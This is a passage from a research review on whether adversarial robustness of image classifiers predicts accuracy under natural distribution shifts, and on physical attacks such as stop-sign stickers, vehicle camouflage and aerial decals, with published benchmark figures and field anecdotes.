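| Single frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Single frames, YTBB-Robust | 0.36 | 0.52 |

Resistance to attack did not predict which of these models did better than expected on ImageNetV2. Resistance to corruptions was a better predictor on all four test sets, although still a poor one on the first two.

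The −0.05 is weaker evidence against claim 3 than it looks, because there was very little effective robustness on ImageNetV2 to predict. The baseline fits the standard models almost perfectly (r² = 1.00), and even the notable exceptions among the more accurate models beat it by only about two points. ImageNetV2 resembles the original test set so closely that it may not disturb many of the features that models use.

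On ObjectNet, a harsher test, the models that resisted attacks did slightly worse than their ordinary accuracy predicts. Moayeri and colleagues had found the same for adversarially trained ResNets, but they assumed that all networks should lose the same fraction of their accuracy. The fitted baseline doesn't need that assumption, so the agreement supports their result, but only weakly, because the correlation also includes models trained on extra data. If those models do well on ObjectNet without resisting attacks, they would make the correlation negative even if adversarial training did no harm.

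Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that raised effective robustness on several natural shifts, and its effects were small and uneven. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had −0.23. The improvements may not come from the number of images, because when Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change.

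### Near-identical video frames and pictures of sculptures

Claim 3 should be most likely to hold for natural changes that resemble tiny perturbations, and the differences between consecutive video frames come close. For each video, the test takes one frame and up to twenty neighbouring frames that look much the same to people. A model fails if it misclassifies any of them. The changes are natural, but scoring a model on its worst frame imitates an attacker who can choose among twenty small changes.

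Models trained against norm-bounded perturbations beat the baseline on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, where their effective robustness averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points, respectively. This is some of the best evidence that resistance to tiny perturbations carries over to unmodified images.

Adversarial training didn't generally make the models more accurate, however. Adversarially trained versions of the ResNet-50 had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points on the first set and 3.9 on the second, but their average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7. If the plain ResNet-50 lies on the baseline, their lower ordinary accuracy must have lowered their accuracy under shift by about 13 points on the first set and 5 on the second. Their predictions were steadier than expected for such inaccurate models, but on average the plain network was right more often, even on its worst frame.

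Other kinds of training can make a model steadier without lowering its accuracy. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), which was trained partly on 300 million extra images, had effective robustness of 2.4 and 7.4 points and kept its high accuracy. On the single frames of YTBB-Robust, a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed pictures had an effective robustness of 5.4 points and a relative robustness of 6.3, so it was more accurate on those frames than the plain network. Two adversarially trained ResNet-50s each had a slightly higher effective robustness of 6.4 points on these frames, but most adversarially trained models gained no relative robustness. JPEG training may have worked because the frames come from compressed video.

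Adversarial training succeeds more clearly on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. One model, which combined adversarial training with layers that remove noise from its activations, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7, a real gain in accuracy on natural images. The noise-removing layers may account for some of that gain, though, and extra training data raised effective robustness on the same test by as much as 29.1 points.

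A painting of a dog usually keeps the dog's shape but loses the texture of its fur. A network that relies less on fine texture should therefore lose less accuracy on paintings. This fits claim 3, although people can see much of the texture of fur.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage in *Beyond Accuracy*, a survey of 326 ImageNet models. Adversarially trained models kept a larger share of their ordinary accuracy on out-of-domain images than the corresponding standard models did. The out-of-domain images were renditions, sketches and three synthetic sets (restyled pictures, edge drawings and silhouettes). Most of these alter or remove texture.

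A model can keep a larger share of its accuracy than another and still give fewer correct answers, as when one falls from 60% to 30% and the other from 80% to 36%. Robustness to attack also doesn't always rise with a model's other strengths. Hesse and colleagues compared models trained on the standard ImageNet dataset with models trained on a larger version of it. The larger dataset improved nearly every quality they measured, including accuracy and robustness to corruptions, but it made vision transformers less robust to attack.

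### Does robust accuracy survive a shift, and does it predict one?

The largest survey, *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), tested 706 models, nearly all adversarially trained, mainly to see whether robust accuracy survives a shift. It compared the models' accuracy on attacked images from the ordinary test set with their accuracy on attacked images from a shifted test set. It also found strong linear relations between results on ordinary and shifted images, so it is easy to misread as evidence for claim 3.

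Robust accuracy on shifted images fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against L-infinity perturbations, 20 points for those trained against L2 perturbations, and 27 points for ImageNet models. The drop was predictable, since for most shifts robust accuracy on ordinary images explained more than 90% of the variation in robust accuracy on shifted ones. Li and colleagues extended the trend line and estimated that an ImageNet model with perfect robust accuracy on ordinary images would have only 43% on shifted ones. Testers who expect a model to be attacked in use should therefore run the attacks on images like those it will receive in use.

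Claim 3 concerns shifted images that have not been adversarially perturbed. Li and colleagues compared models' robust accuracy on unshifted images with their standard accuracy on shifted ones, and found no evident correlation on CIFAR-10 and a weak one on ImageNet. They attribute the CIFAR-10 result partly to the models they had trained themselves to add to the collection, many of which had high accuracy but poor robustness.

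A single model's robust accuracy and accuracy under shift can be far apart. The table reports robust accuracy for an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Accuracy under shift gives equal weight to the fifteen common corruptions and to four natural shifts: two remakes of the CIFAR-10 test set, shrunken ImageNet photographs and shrunken renditions from ImageNet-R.

| CIFAR-10 model | Trained to withstand | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy under shift |
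|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | Corruptions | 96.5% | 1.0% | 83.5% |
| PLAT | Corruptions | 94.7% | 0.1% | 80.3% |
| BDM | Tiny perturbations | 93.2% | 70.7% | 76.0% |
| DyART | Tiny perturbations | 93.6% | 64.7% | 77.2% |
| ReColor | Changes of colour | 93.4% | 8.5% | 78.0% |
| TRADES | Tiny perturbations | 84.9% | 52.6% | 66.5% |
| StAdv | Slight warping | 86.2% | 0.1% | 66.8% |

CARD-Deck and PLAT fail under almost every attack, but they classify more shifted images correctly than BDM, which has the highest robust accuracy in the survey's CIFAR-10 ranking. Choosing among the three by robust accuracy would therefore mean picking the worst one for unattacked images. However, the comparison favours CARD-Deck and PLAT because their developers built them for corruptions, which make up half of the shift score.

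ReColor and StAdv allow a fairer comparison, since neither was built for corruptions. ReColor and DyART have almost the same ordinary accuracy and differ by 56 points in robust accuracy, but their accuracy under shift differs by less than one point. StAdv and TRADES differ by more than 52 points in robust accuracy and by 0.3 points under shift. Training against colour changes may help ReColor with the brightness and contrast corruptions, but StAdv has no obvious advantage of this kind.

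These models also show how ordinary accuracy can create a misleading correlation. Li and colleagues give full scores for twenty leading or well-known CIFAR-10 models trained against tiny perturbations, including BDM, DyART and TRADES. Across the twenty, accuracy under shift has a correlation of 0.88 with robust accuracy and 0.995 with ordinary accuracy. Once ordinary accuracy is held fixed, the correlation between robust accuracy and accuracy under shift drops to about −0.4, which could easily be chance with so few models. The most robust models tend to be better classifiers overall, which is enough to explain the 0.88, so that correlation is not strong support for claim 3.

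Among standard CIFAR-10 models, ordinary accuracy explained almost none of the variation in accuracy under two kinds of random noise, whereas among adversarially trained models it explained about 80%. Ford and colleagues' formula suggests that the distance to the nearest error would help predict the standard models' accuracy under noise, but testing a model on noisy pictures is simpler than estimating its accuracy on them from an attack.

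Robust accuracy does not reliably predict robustness even to other digital attacks. On CIFAR-10, robustness to L-infinity perturbations predicted robustness to colour changes but explained almost none of the variation in robustness to an attack that warps the image slightly.

### Models that learn from images and text

Image-text models are the clearest example of models that handle natural shifts well but tiny perturbations badly. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures from the web with their captions. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest match.

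Hesse and colleagues found that models of this kind were very robust to domain changes. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) reports that the same family is highly susceptible to small, carefully chosen changes to a picture, which move the network's internal description of it away from the matching phrase. Malik found that chatbots with image input remain vulnerable, which suggests that this weakness carries over to larger systems.

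CLIP is fragile to tiny perturbations but performs well on images from new sources, so this fragility doesn't always mean brittleness in new surroundings. CLIP's fragile patterns may hold across many places and styles because its training pictures came from so many sources. Or CLIP may have enough other features to use when a shift breaks the fragile ones. The surveys can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, a tester who rejected every model with a robust accuracy near zero would reject some of the models that perform best on images from new sources.

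Making CLIP more resistant to attack doesn't seem to help it under natural shift. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 image-text models, including six versions of CLIP that other researchers had adversarially fine-tuned. On ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs chosen because ResNet-50 networks misclassify them, the fine-tuned versions scored 34.17%, below plain CLIP. SigLIP2, a newer image-text model, did best overall.

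ImageNet-A may exaggerate the harm from fine-tuning. Taori and colleagues found that among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. If CLIP follows a similar pattern, fine-tuning that lowered its ImageNet accuracy by only two points could lower its ImageNet-A accuracy by sixteen. Jia and colleagues describe the models' ImageNet accuracy as comparable, but a small difference could still matter.

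Results on common corruptions are similar. *LORE* (2025), which proposes a gentler way to fine-tune CLIP's image network to resist attacks, reports that stronger training perturbations led to larger losses on corrupted ImageNet pictures. Its method had smaller losses than an earlier one, but they still grew with perturbation strength. Kireev and colleagues found the same trend in small networks.

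### How robust the best models are

Models built to resist tiny perturbations still fail often. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every entry with the same set of attacks. The best CIFAR-10 model scored 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. It therefore misclassified about a quarter of the attacked images, even though they are thumbnails with only ten possible labels. On ImageNet, at half that budget, 30 models averaged 46.69% robust accuracy. The reviewed models date from 2024 or earlier, so some newer ones may do better.

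Bunzel also found that the protected ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than standard models of the same design. For the CIFAR-10 models trained against L-infinity perturbations, the gap was 7.6 points, although many of those comparisons use a related design because no published figure exists for the exact one.

The equation for relative robustness turns this into a break-even point. If accuracy under a natural shift falls by about a point for every point of ordinary accuracy lost, adversarial training has to raise effective robustness by around 8.5 points on ImageNet photographs before users in new conditions benefit. The gain on ImageNet-R was well above that threshold, but the average gains on video frames were below it.

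### What a correlation across models can miss

Nearly all standard models have a robust accuracy close to zero at the usual perturbation budgets, so it can't be used to rank them. It also gives misleading correlations when a survey mixes them with adversarially trained models. If 90 standard models all score zero and 10 adversarially trained ones all score 50%, the correlation between robust accuracy and accuracy under shift is 0.3 times the difference between the two groups' average accuracy under shift, measured in standard deviations. Even if the adversarially trained models were a full standard deviation better, the correlation would be just 0.3, so a low correlation can hide a large benefit. A high correlation still wouldn't help in choosing among the 90 standard models, because they all have the same robust accuracy.

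The problem is worse for tasks beyond classification. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) covers 76 segmentation models, which label every pixel, and 61 object detectors, which find and label the objects in a scene. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 made almost every segmentation model fail completely, so correlations at that budget were meaningless. Segmentation models that did better under L2 attacks also tended to do better on corrupted images, but the relation was not strong. Among the detectors, results under attack did not correlate with results on the worst corruption, but scores on that corruption were so low that the lack of correlation is weak evidence either way. There is therefore especially little reason to assume that the classification results carry over to detectors for vehicles.

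Taori and colleagues reduced the problem by using perturbation budgets as small as 0.5/255, but Crawford and colleagues' results suggest that scores at such budgets partly reflect chance differences in training.

A correlation, even a strong one, also does not show what causes it. In Taori and colleagues' survey, accuracy on artificially brightened or blurred pictures was among the better predictors of effective robustness on new photographs. Yet models trained on such pictures showed no substantial gain in effective robustness on the new photographs, so something else about the models must have raised both scores.

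A lack of correlation is equally hard to interpret. Image-text models do well under natural shift and badly under attack, so adding them to a survey would lower the correlation between the two kinds of robustness. This could happen even if non-robust features caused some of the errors under shift, because the benefit of varied training data might outweigh the harm from those features.

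## Laboratory tests of physical attacks

Claim 4 is that physical attacks, such as a sticker on a road sign or a painted pattern on a vehicle, exploit the same features as tiny perturbations. If that is right, training a network to resist either kind of attack should also make it more resistant to the other. Tests on faces, road signs and videos mostly contradict this prediction in both directions. But they are weaker evidence against the claim than they seem, because a network can learn to resist one kind of attack without changing the features it uses.

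### How a sticker differs from a tiny perturbation

A norm-bounded attacker can change every pixel slightly, while an attacker with a sticker can change only a few pixels but by as much as the printer allows. Suppose a patch covers 5% of the pixels in a 224×224 colour image and changes each of their colour values by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each change is about 16 times a limit of 8/255, and the patch's L2 norm is √(7,526 × 0.5²), or about 43. A perturbation within that limit has an L2 norm of at most 12.2 if it covers the whole image, and at most 2.7 if it covers only the area of the patch.

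A perturbation with a larger norm doesn't necessarily change a classifier's score more. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the weights have equal absolute values that add up to 1. The tiny perturbation can move the score by 8/255, or 0.031. The patch can move it by only 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025, even though its L2 norm is three and a half times as large.

The comparison changes if the classifier depends heavily on one part of the image. Suppose adversarial training halves the total weight, but 40% of what remains lies under the patch. The tiny perturbation can now move the score by only 0.016, while the patch can move it by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.10, four times as far as before. If the scores on ordinary images stay the same, the training has made the classifier less vulnerable to the tiny perturbation but more vulnerable to the patch. Real networks aren't linear, especially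 for changes as large as 0.5, but the example shows that protection against one attack may not extend to the other, even when both act on the same weights.

### Stickers on a stop sign

In the best-known early test, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers that looked like graffiti on a real stop sign. A small road-sign classifier labeled it a speed limit sign, as intended, in 100% of the photographs taken in the laboratory and 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car. A second classifier, trained on German signs, made the intended mistake in 87.5% of the frames.

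These experiments showed that a physical attack could work at different distances and angles. They don't indicate how often one would succeed against a complete driving system, because the classifiers received cropped pictures of the sign and successive frames from one drive are nearly identical. Eykholt and colleagues also explain that an attacker can't simply print a tiny perturbation, because a camera may not register changes that small and printers don't reproduce colours exactly.

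### Robust models against stickers and eyeglass frames

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether protection against tiny perturbations also helps against physical attacks. They used the stop-sign stickers and an attack on face recognition in which a person wears patterned eyeglass frames. They drew the stickers and frames onto digital images, so printing, viewing angle and lighting did not weaken the attacks. Real versions would probably do less damage.

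The face network had to tell ten people apart, and the frames covered 6.5% of each picture. The best adversarially trained version had an accuracy below 40% under strong attacks. With no attack, its accuracy was below 70%, compared with 98.94% for the standard network.

Wu and colleagues also tried randomised smoothing, one of the main defences against L2 perturbations. In this method, a network labels many noisy copies of a picture and the most common label is used. On faces, randomised smoothing did even worse than adversarial training, with accuracy below 20% under fairly weak attacks and often close to zero under strong ones.

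Smoothing worked better on road signs. The table shows the best version of each method. The last two rows are for networks that Wu and colleagues trained on pictures partly covered by an adversarial rectangle. The two versions differ in how thoroughly the training searched for the rectangle's most harmful position.

| Training | Stop signs, no attack | Stop signs with stickers | All signs, no attack |
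|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 25% | 98.69% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 97.5% | 42.5% | 96.95% |
| Randomised smoothing | 100% | 62.5% | 98.22% |
| Rectangles, thorough search | 100% | 90.5% | 92.51% |
| Rectangles, faster search | 100% | 84% | 95.82% |

The test used only 40 stop signs, so adversarial training's advantage over standard training amounts to seven signs. Most of the other adversarially trained versions did little or no better than the standard network. The gap between these methods and rectangle training is too large to be explained by the small sample.

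Failed training can't explain why the adversarially trained networks did so badly against stickers and eyeglass frames, because they resisted the attacks they were trained for. At 8/255, the version in the table scored 86.76% across all types of sign, compared with 24.65% for the standard network. On faces, the standard network scored zero at 8/255 and a network trained with gradually increasing budgets scored 73.62%, though the latter was much less accurate under the eyeglass attack than the version that stayed just below 40%.

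### Protection in the other direction

Training on rectangles also helped greatly against the eyeglass frames, which aren't rectangular. It also worked against patches shaped like triangles and hearts, so the networks hadn't just learned to recognise a rectangle.

Rectangle training did not protect the face networks against tiny perturbations. All four rectangle-trained face networks scored zero at 8/255, the same as the standard network, and 33% to 41% at 2/255, below the standard network's 44%. The road-sign networks gained some protection, scoring 39% to 47% at 8/255, up from 24.65%, but still about 40 points below the adversarially trained network.

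Wu and colleagues also tested a single patch designed to work on many different pictures. The results for networks trained against tiny perturbations were mixed:

| Task and patch size | Standard | Adversarial, L-infinity | Randomised smoothing | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 5% of the picture | 80.69% | 48.26% | 61.99% | 98.72% |
| Faces, 10% | 41.21% | 34.38% | 36.26% | 97.83% |
| Faces, 20% | 9.76% | 23.54% | 24.68% | 81.24% |
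| Signs, 5% | 75.87% | 86.93% | 83.28% | 90.68% |
| Signs, 10% | 58.62% | 70.21% | 68.17% | 88.41% |
| Signs, 20% | 33.10% | 51.13% | 48.79% | 72.30% |

On road signs, adversarial training helped at every patch size, by up to 18 points. On faces, every adversarially trained version Wu and colleagues tried did worse than the standard network against the smallest patch and better against the largest. One possible reason for the poor results with small patches, based on the linear example above, is that adversarial training made the face networks rely more heavily on a few parts of the face. They didn't test this explanation.

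### The same comparison on video

Lo and Patel (2020) made a larger comparison in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*. They trained networks to recognise human actions, such as sports, and attacked them in four ways. One attack changed every pixel by up to 4/255. The others could change pixels by any amount, but only within a rectangle covering about 7% of each frame, within a border covering about a third of the frame, or at 100 scattered pixels.

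| Trained on | No attack | Tiny perturbations | Rectangle | Border | Scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered videos | 89.0% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Tiny perturbations | 78.6% | 49.0% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 67.1% |
| Rectangles | 82.6% | 12.5% | 69.0% | 54.0% | 17.6% |
| Borders | 84.6% | 7.1% | 3.9% | 80.5% | 12.2% |
| Scattered pixels | 83.5% | 36.9% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 69.5% |

Training against tiny perturbations barely helped against rectangle attacks, and training on rectangles helped only slightly against tiny perturbations. So the same pattern appears in a different task with much larger networks. Each attack took only five steps, and attacks with more steps might lower all these scores.

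The scattered-pixel results are the most surprising. Training against tiny perturbations raised accuracy under this attack from 8.4% to 67.1%, even though the attack can change a pixel by more than sixty times the training budget. Exceeding the per-pixel budget is evidently not enough to defeat a robust model. It seems to matter more that a patch concentrates its changes in one place, where they can form a larger pattern. Scattered pixels look like random noise, which adversarial training often helps models resist.

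### What failed transfer implies about a shared cause

Wu and colleagues' face networks show that a network can be vulnerable to either tiny perturbations or patches without being very vulnerable to the other. Their adversarially trained networks relied less on features that a change of 8/255 can reverse, but were still easy to fool with eyeglass frames. The rectangle-trained networks withstood most patches, even though they remained just as fragile to tiny perturbations. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that both attacks work only through the same features, because removing those features would then stop both.

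Patches may still exploit non-robust features in a standard network. Training on rectangles may teach a network to discount any small region that conflicts with the rest of the image. Such a network would resist patches whatever features they exploited, but would still fail when small changes across the whole image all pushed it toward the same wrong answer.

Lo and Patel's border results suggest that this kind of learning is common. Training on borders left accuracy under the rectangle attack at 3.9%, even though both attacks use conspicuous patterns with no limit on contrast and could easily exploit the same features. The network may have learned to ignore the edge of the frame. If protection can fail to transfer between two attacks this similar, its failure to transfer between patches and tiny perturbations is weaker evidence that the two have different causes than it first appears.

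In another experiment that supports this, they trained one network on both kinds of attack, with shared filters but separate normalisation layers, which rescale the filters' outputs. With the layers for tiny perturbations, the network scored 46.4% against tiny perturbations and 7.7% against rectangles. With the layers for rectangles, it scored 23.5% and 65.6% respectively. Rescaling the outputs of the same filters was enough to change which attack the network resisted better.

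Some direct evidence also supports a shared cause. Some protection against one kind of attack transfers to the other, most clearly on road signs. The laboratory attacks on both sides of these comparisons also use the gradient of the same network's loss, so they start from the same information about which changes would hurt the network. But the gradient would reveal harmful changes whether the cause was a brittle texture, interference between features or a meaningful shape, so its use in both attacks doesn't establish that they exploit the same thing.

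Whatever the cause, someone choosing a classifier can't reliably use a network's robust accuracy at 8/255 to predict its accuracy under a patch, or the reverse.

### Camouflaged vehicles

Recent work has moved from flat stickers to patterns that cover most of a vehicle, so they can work from many directions. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested one on a car in a driving simulator. They measured average precision, which is 100% when a detector finds every vehicle and makes no false detections. Average precision fell from 90.17% to 2.16% for the detector they designed the pattern against, and to between 6.28% and 28.25% for five other detectors.

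An older camouflage on the same car left average precision at 86.81%, so the drop depended on the pattern's design, not just on the car having an unusual pattern.

In the simulator, the camouflage remained effective in different weather, with the detector's average precision between 1.86% at night and 5.25% at noon. It was least effective from ground level, where average precision was 12.53%. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the tyres, which the pattern didn't cover and which are a strong cue for detectors. From 15 degrees upwards, average precision was zero. However, from 60 degrees it was only 45.30% even for the ordinary car, so part of the camouflage's apparent success at steep angles is due to the detector's already poor performance there.

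They also printed the pattern and applied it to a 1:24 scale model. The attack was less effective there than in the simulator, and it was again less effective at low camera angles.

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a similar comparison with a 1:18 scale model. The team counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence in the vehicle fell below 50%.

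| Detectors | Simulator | Scale model |
|---|---|---|
| Used to design the pattern | 76.81% | 65.71% |
| Other convolutional networks | 82.08% | 72.76% |
| Other vision transformers | 79.99% | 70.63% |

A loss of about 10 points is modest, and the pattern worked at least as well on detectors that Liu and colleagues had not used to design it. This is good evidence that such attacks can still work after being printed and photographed. However, photographing a toy-sized car from proportionally closer reproduces the apparent size of a full-size car, but not the haze between a distant camera and its target, the movement of an aircraft or the way full-size paint reflects sunlight.

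### Decals seen from above

A flat decal on a vehicle's roof was much less effective. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested two-metre decals in a simulated city, using 2,534 overhead views of three vehicles. Most of the networks attacked were segmentation models, and an attack on one of these succeeded if the model no longer outlined the vehicle well enough.

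Success depended heavily on the viewing conditions. These are the results for one segmentation model, SegFormer-B0:

| Condition | Highest success rate | Lowest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Camera angle from vertical | 28.9% (0 to 10 degrees) | 0% (60 to 70 degrees) |
| Altitude, near-vertical views | 69.1% (19 to 30 metres) | 3.6% (50 to 63 metres) |
| Time of day | 17.4% (morning) | 10.8% (evening) |

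The requirements of printing and photography also made the attack succeed much less often. With a smaller decal, the success rate fell from 4.2% when the pattern was unrestricted to 0.1% when it had to be coarse enough for the camera to resolve, use a limited palette and stay close to a plausible design.

The choice of network mattered even more. Across six segmentation models, the two-metre decal's success rate ranged from 1.7% to 76.8%. Shrestha and colleagues didn't measure these models' robust accuracy, but almost every segmentation model in the earlier survey failed completely at 8/255. If these six are typical, a standard perturbation test would have given them nearly the same score.

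Their controls also show that an attack's effect is easy to overstate. Against four object detectors, the decal succeeded in 2.9% to 6.8% of cases, but an ordinary printed design of the same size caused failures in 1.1% to 4.9%. After subtracting the control's failure rate, the largest effect was 2.6 percentage points.

The result also depends on the choice of control. When used to hide a vehicle from SegFormer-B0, the adversarial decal had an overall success rate of 12.7%, compared with 0.1% for the ordinary design and 8.2% for a plain grey square of the same size. Using the ordinary design as the control makes nearly all of the effect look adversarial, even though the grey square achieved about two-thirds of it without any adversarial pattern.

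Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal and photographed two die-cast vehicles with and without it. In the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated range of altitudes, the detector found the vehicle every time, with or without the decal. They calculate that the true success rate is at most 13.3%, with 95% confidence:

$$1-0.05^{1/21}\approx 0.133$$

This limit is just above the 12.1% that Shrestha and colleagues expected from simulation, so the test can't establish that the printed decal did worse than the simulated one. The limit also assumes that the 21 pairs are independent, although they came from only seven camera poses. Counting each pose once would raise it to about 35%. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying their limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

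Other researchers' results are mixed. Shrestha and colleagues recount that Hartnett and colleagues found printed patches much harder to use against overhead detectors than earlier work had suggested, and that Woo and Lee found a large gap between digital and physical results. However, Du and colleagues reported that patches placed on and near cars worked against an overhead detector.

### Brittle patterns or exaggerated meaningful ones

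A conspicuous patch doesn't have to use non-robust features. A pattern that no change of 8/255 can reverse may be easy to reverse with a change sixteen times as large. The L2 norm of 43 in the earlier example is also above 30, the norm at which perturbations that Gaziv and colleagues made with a robust model led people to name a different animal. A patch can therefore add something meaningful, such as an exaggerated eye or wheel, or cover something the network relies on.

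Ordinary stickers can fool a network too. In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) placed ready-made decorative stickers on a person's face, choosing only their position and angle and leaving the eyes and mouth uncovered. In their most successful case, the face-recognition network was wrong in 98.46% of video frames as the person moved. Nobody designed these stickers to contain a brittle pattern, but they might contain one by accident, since Wei and colleagues tried many positions and kept those that worked. However, the positions that worked usually lay close together, and the network's confidence in the wrong person fell gradually with distance from the best position. That seems more like the effect of a visible shape in a particular place than of a fine pattern that must line up exactly.

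Cameras also limit which brittle patterns an attacker can use. Liu and colleagues say that fine, noisy patterns tend to disappear when a camera views an object from changing distances and angles. When they stopped requiring a smooth pattern, the attack's success rate in the simulator fell by 13 to 14 points. Physical attackers therefore can't rely on the finest non-robust features, but they may still use coarser ones, which the frequency experiments found in standard networks.

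Shrestha and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence, from aerial images. They compared patches designed for a single image with general-purpose patches designed to work on every vehicle. On the same 24 images, with no restrictions on colour or detail, the single-image patches made the network miss 47.0% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch, while the general-purpose patch made it miss 6.5%. The figure for the printable general-purpose decal was 3.0%.

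Patches designed for a single image made a network miss nearly half of the vehicle outside the patch, which covering part of the roof can't easily explain. These patches probably exploit something closer to what tiny perturbations exploit, although interference between features could also produce this effect. They work only on the exact image they were designed for, so they aren't a practical physical attack. The printable decal mostly affected the pixels beneath it, much as a grey square would.

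But even the printable decal did more than hide the roof. Three versions had the same number of colours and similar lightness and saturation but different hues, and their success rates on SegFormer-B0 ranged from 3.5% to 13.6%. It is hard to see why hue alone would matter so much if the decals only hid the roof. Shrestha and colleagues made only one decal for each set of colours, so some of the difference may be due to chance, but it was several times larger than the usual variation between repeated runs.

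Repeating Ilyas and colleagues' fixed-rule relabelling experiment with patches instead of tiny perturbations could help to separate these explanations. A new network would learn "truck" only from patches in which people could see nothing like a truck. If it then recognised real trucks, the patches would have to contain predictive patterns that people don't notice. If it recognised only the patches themselves, they would be closer to the bugs that Nakkiran found. None of these studies ran that experiment, so it is still unknown how much physical attacks depend on non-robust features in standard networks.

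## Reports from systems in use and military trials

Failures outside the laboratory could show whether non-robust features matter in practice, but the public record is small and selective. Authors and journalists retell surprising or funny failures, and nobody counts the cases in which the same trick failed to fool a system. The reports can therefore establish that a kind of failure happens, but not how common it is.

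Reports from systems in use and military trials rarely contain enough detail to identify why a classifier failed. The best sign of a non-robust feature would be that people still recognise the object and that a different change of the same size would not cause the error. If almost any large change would have caused it, the simpler explanation is that the input was unlike the training data. If a person would make the same mistake from the same image, the case is ordinary deception.

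### Marines in a cardboard box

Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA's Squad X programme was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad of soldiers. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch the robot undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

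Scharre heard this account from Phil Root, a DARPA official. It is probably first-hand, but it describes an informal exercise without published measurements. We don't know how often the system detected Marines who walked up normally that day, so we can't tell how much the disguises helped them avoid detection.

Scharre attributes the failure to distributional shift, meaning that the system received inputs unlike its training data, and this is the most plausible explanation. A detector that had learned only the outline of a walking person, a robust feature, would probably also miss a somersaulting Marine or a moving box. Training the detector against tiny perturbations would not have supplied the missing examples. The fir tree might also have fooled a distant human sentry, but the somersaults would not have. Scharre also cautioned that the exercise did not reflect what such systems could do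 by 2023.

### Tyres on Russian bombers

Satellite images from August 2023 show car tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2 air base. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) bases its explanation of the tyres' purpose on a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. Moore said that when tyres cover the wings, many computer vision models "have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

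This is weaker confirmation than the headline implies. Moore was giving a general example in a discussion of AI models and data, and didn't name a model, a test or a weapon that had missed. Some observers had suggested that the tyres might physically protect against drones. The War Zone thinks the tyres were probably a response to missiles that compare infrared images with a stored library. Such a system can work without a neural network, and if it does, its failure isn't evidence about the features that neural networks learn.

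The tyres don't seem to fool people, at least in good pictures, since journalists could still identify the bombers in commercial satellite images. But tyres across a wing are a large change, and there is no evidence that their exact arrangement matters. The simplest explanation is again that the input was unfamiliar to the model, and Moore's proposed remedy fits this explanation. She wanted users to be able to label new images and retrain a model quickly. She warned that if this took six months, the enemy could put something else on the wings the next day.

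Russia has also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac. This is closer to ordinary deception, because a silhouette might mislead a person looking at a blurred image. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* describes warships with large areas painted black, probably to break up their outlines in infrared images. If the paint works, it does so by hiding a robust feature, the ship's outline.

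### Road tests of commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, provide much better documentation. They tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 that display the road signs they detect. They reproduced three published attacks meant to keep a sign from being detected, including the method behind Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign stickers. Because the carmakers' software is secret, they designed the patterns on two research detectors and hoped the patterns would also work on the cars.

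Every car recognised the unaltered signs in all three runs. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and research detector, 28 never hid the sign, and two hid it in all three runs. The average success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers' tests on models that the attackers had not used to design the pattern.

| Car and sign | Combinations that hid the sign | Car keeps a detected sign in memory |
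|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

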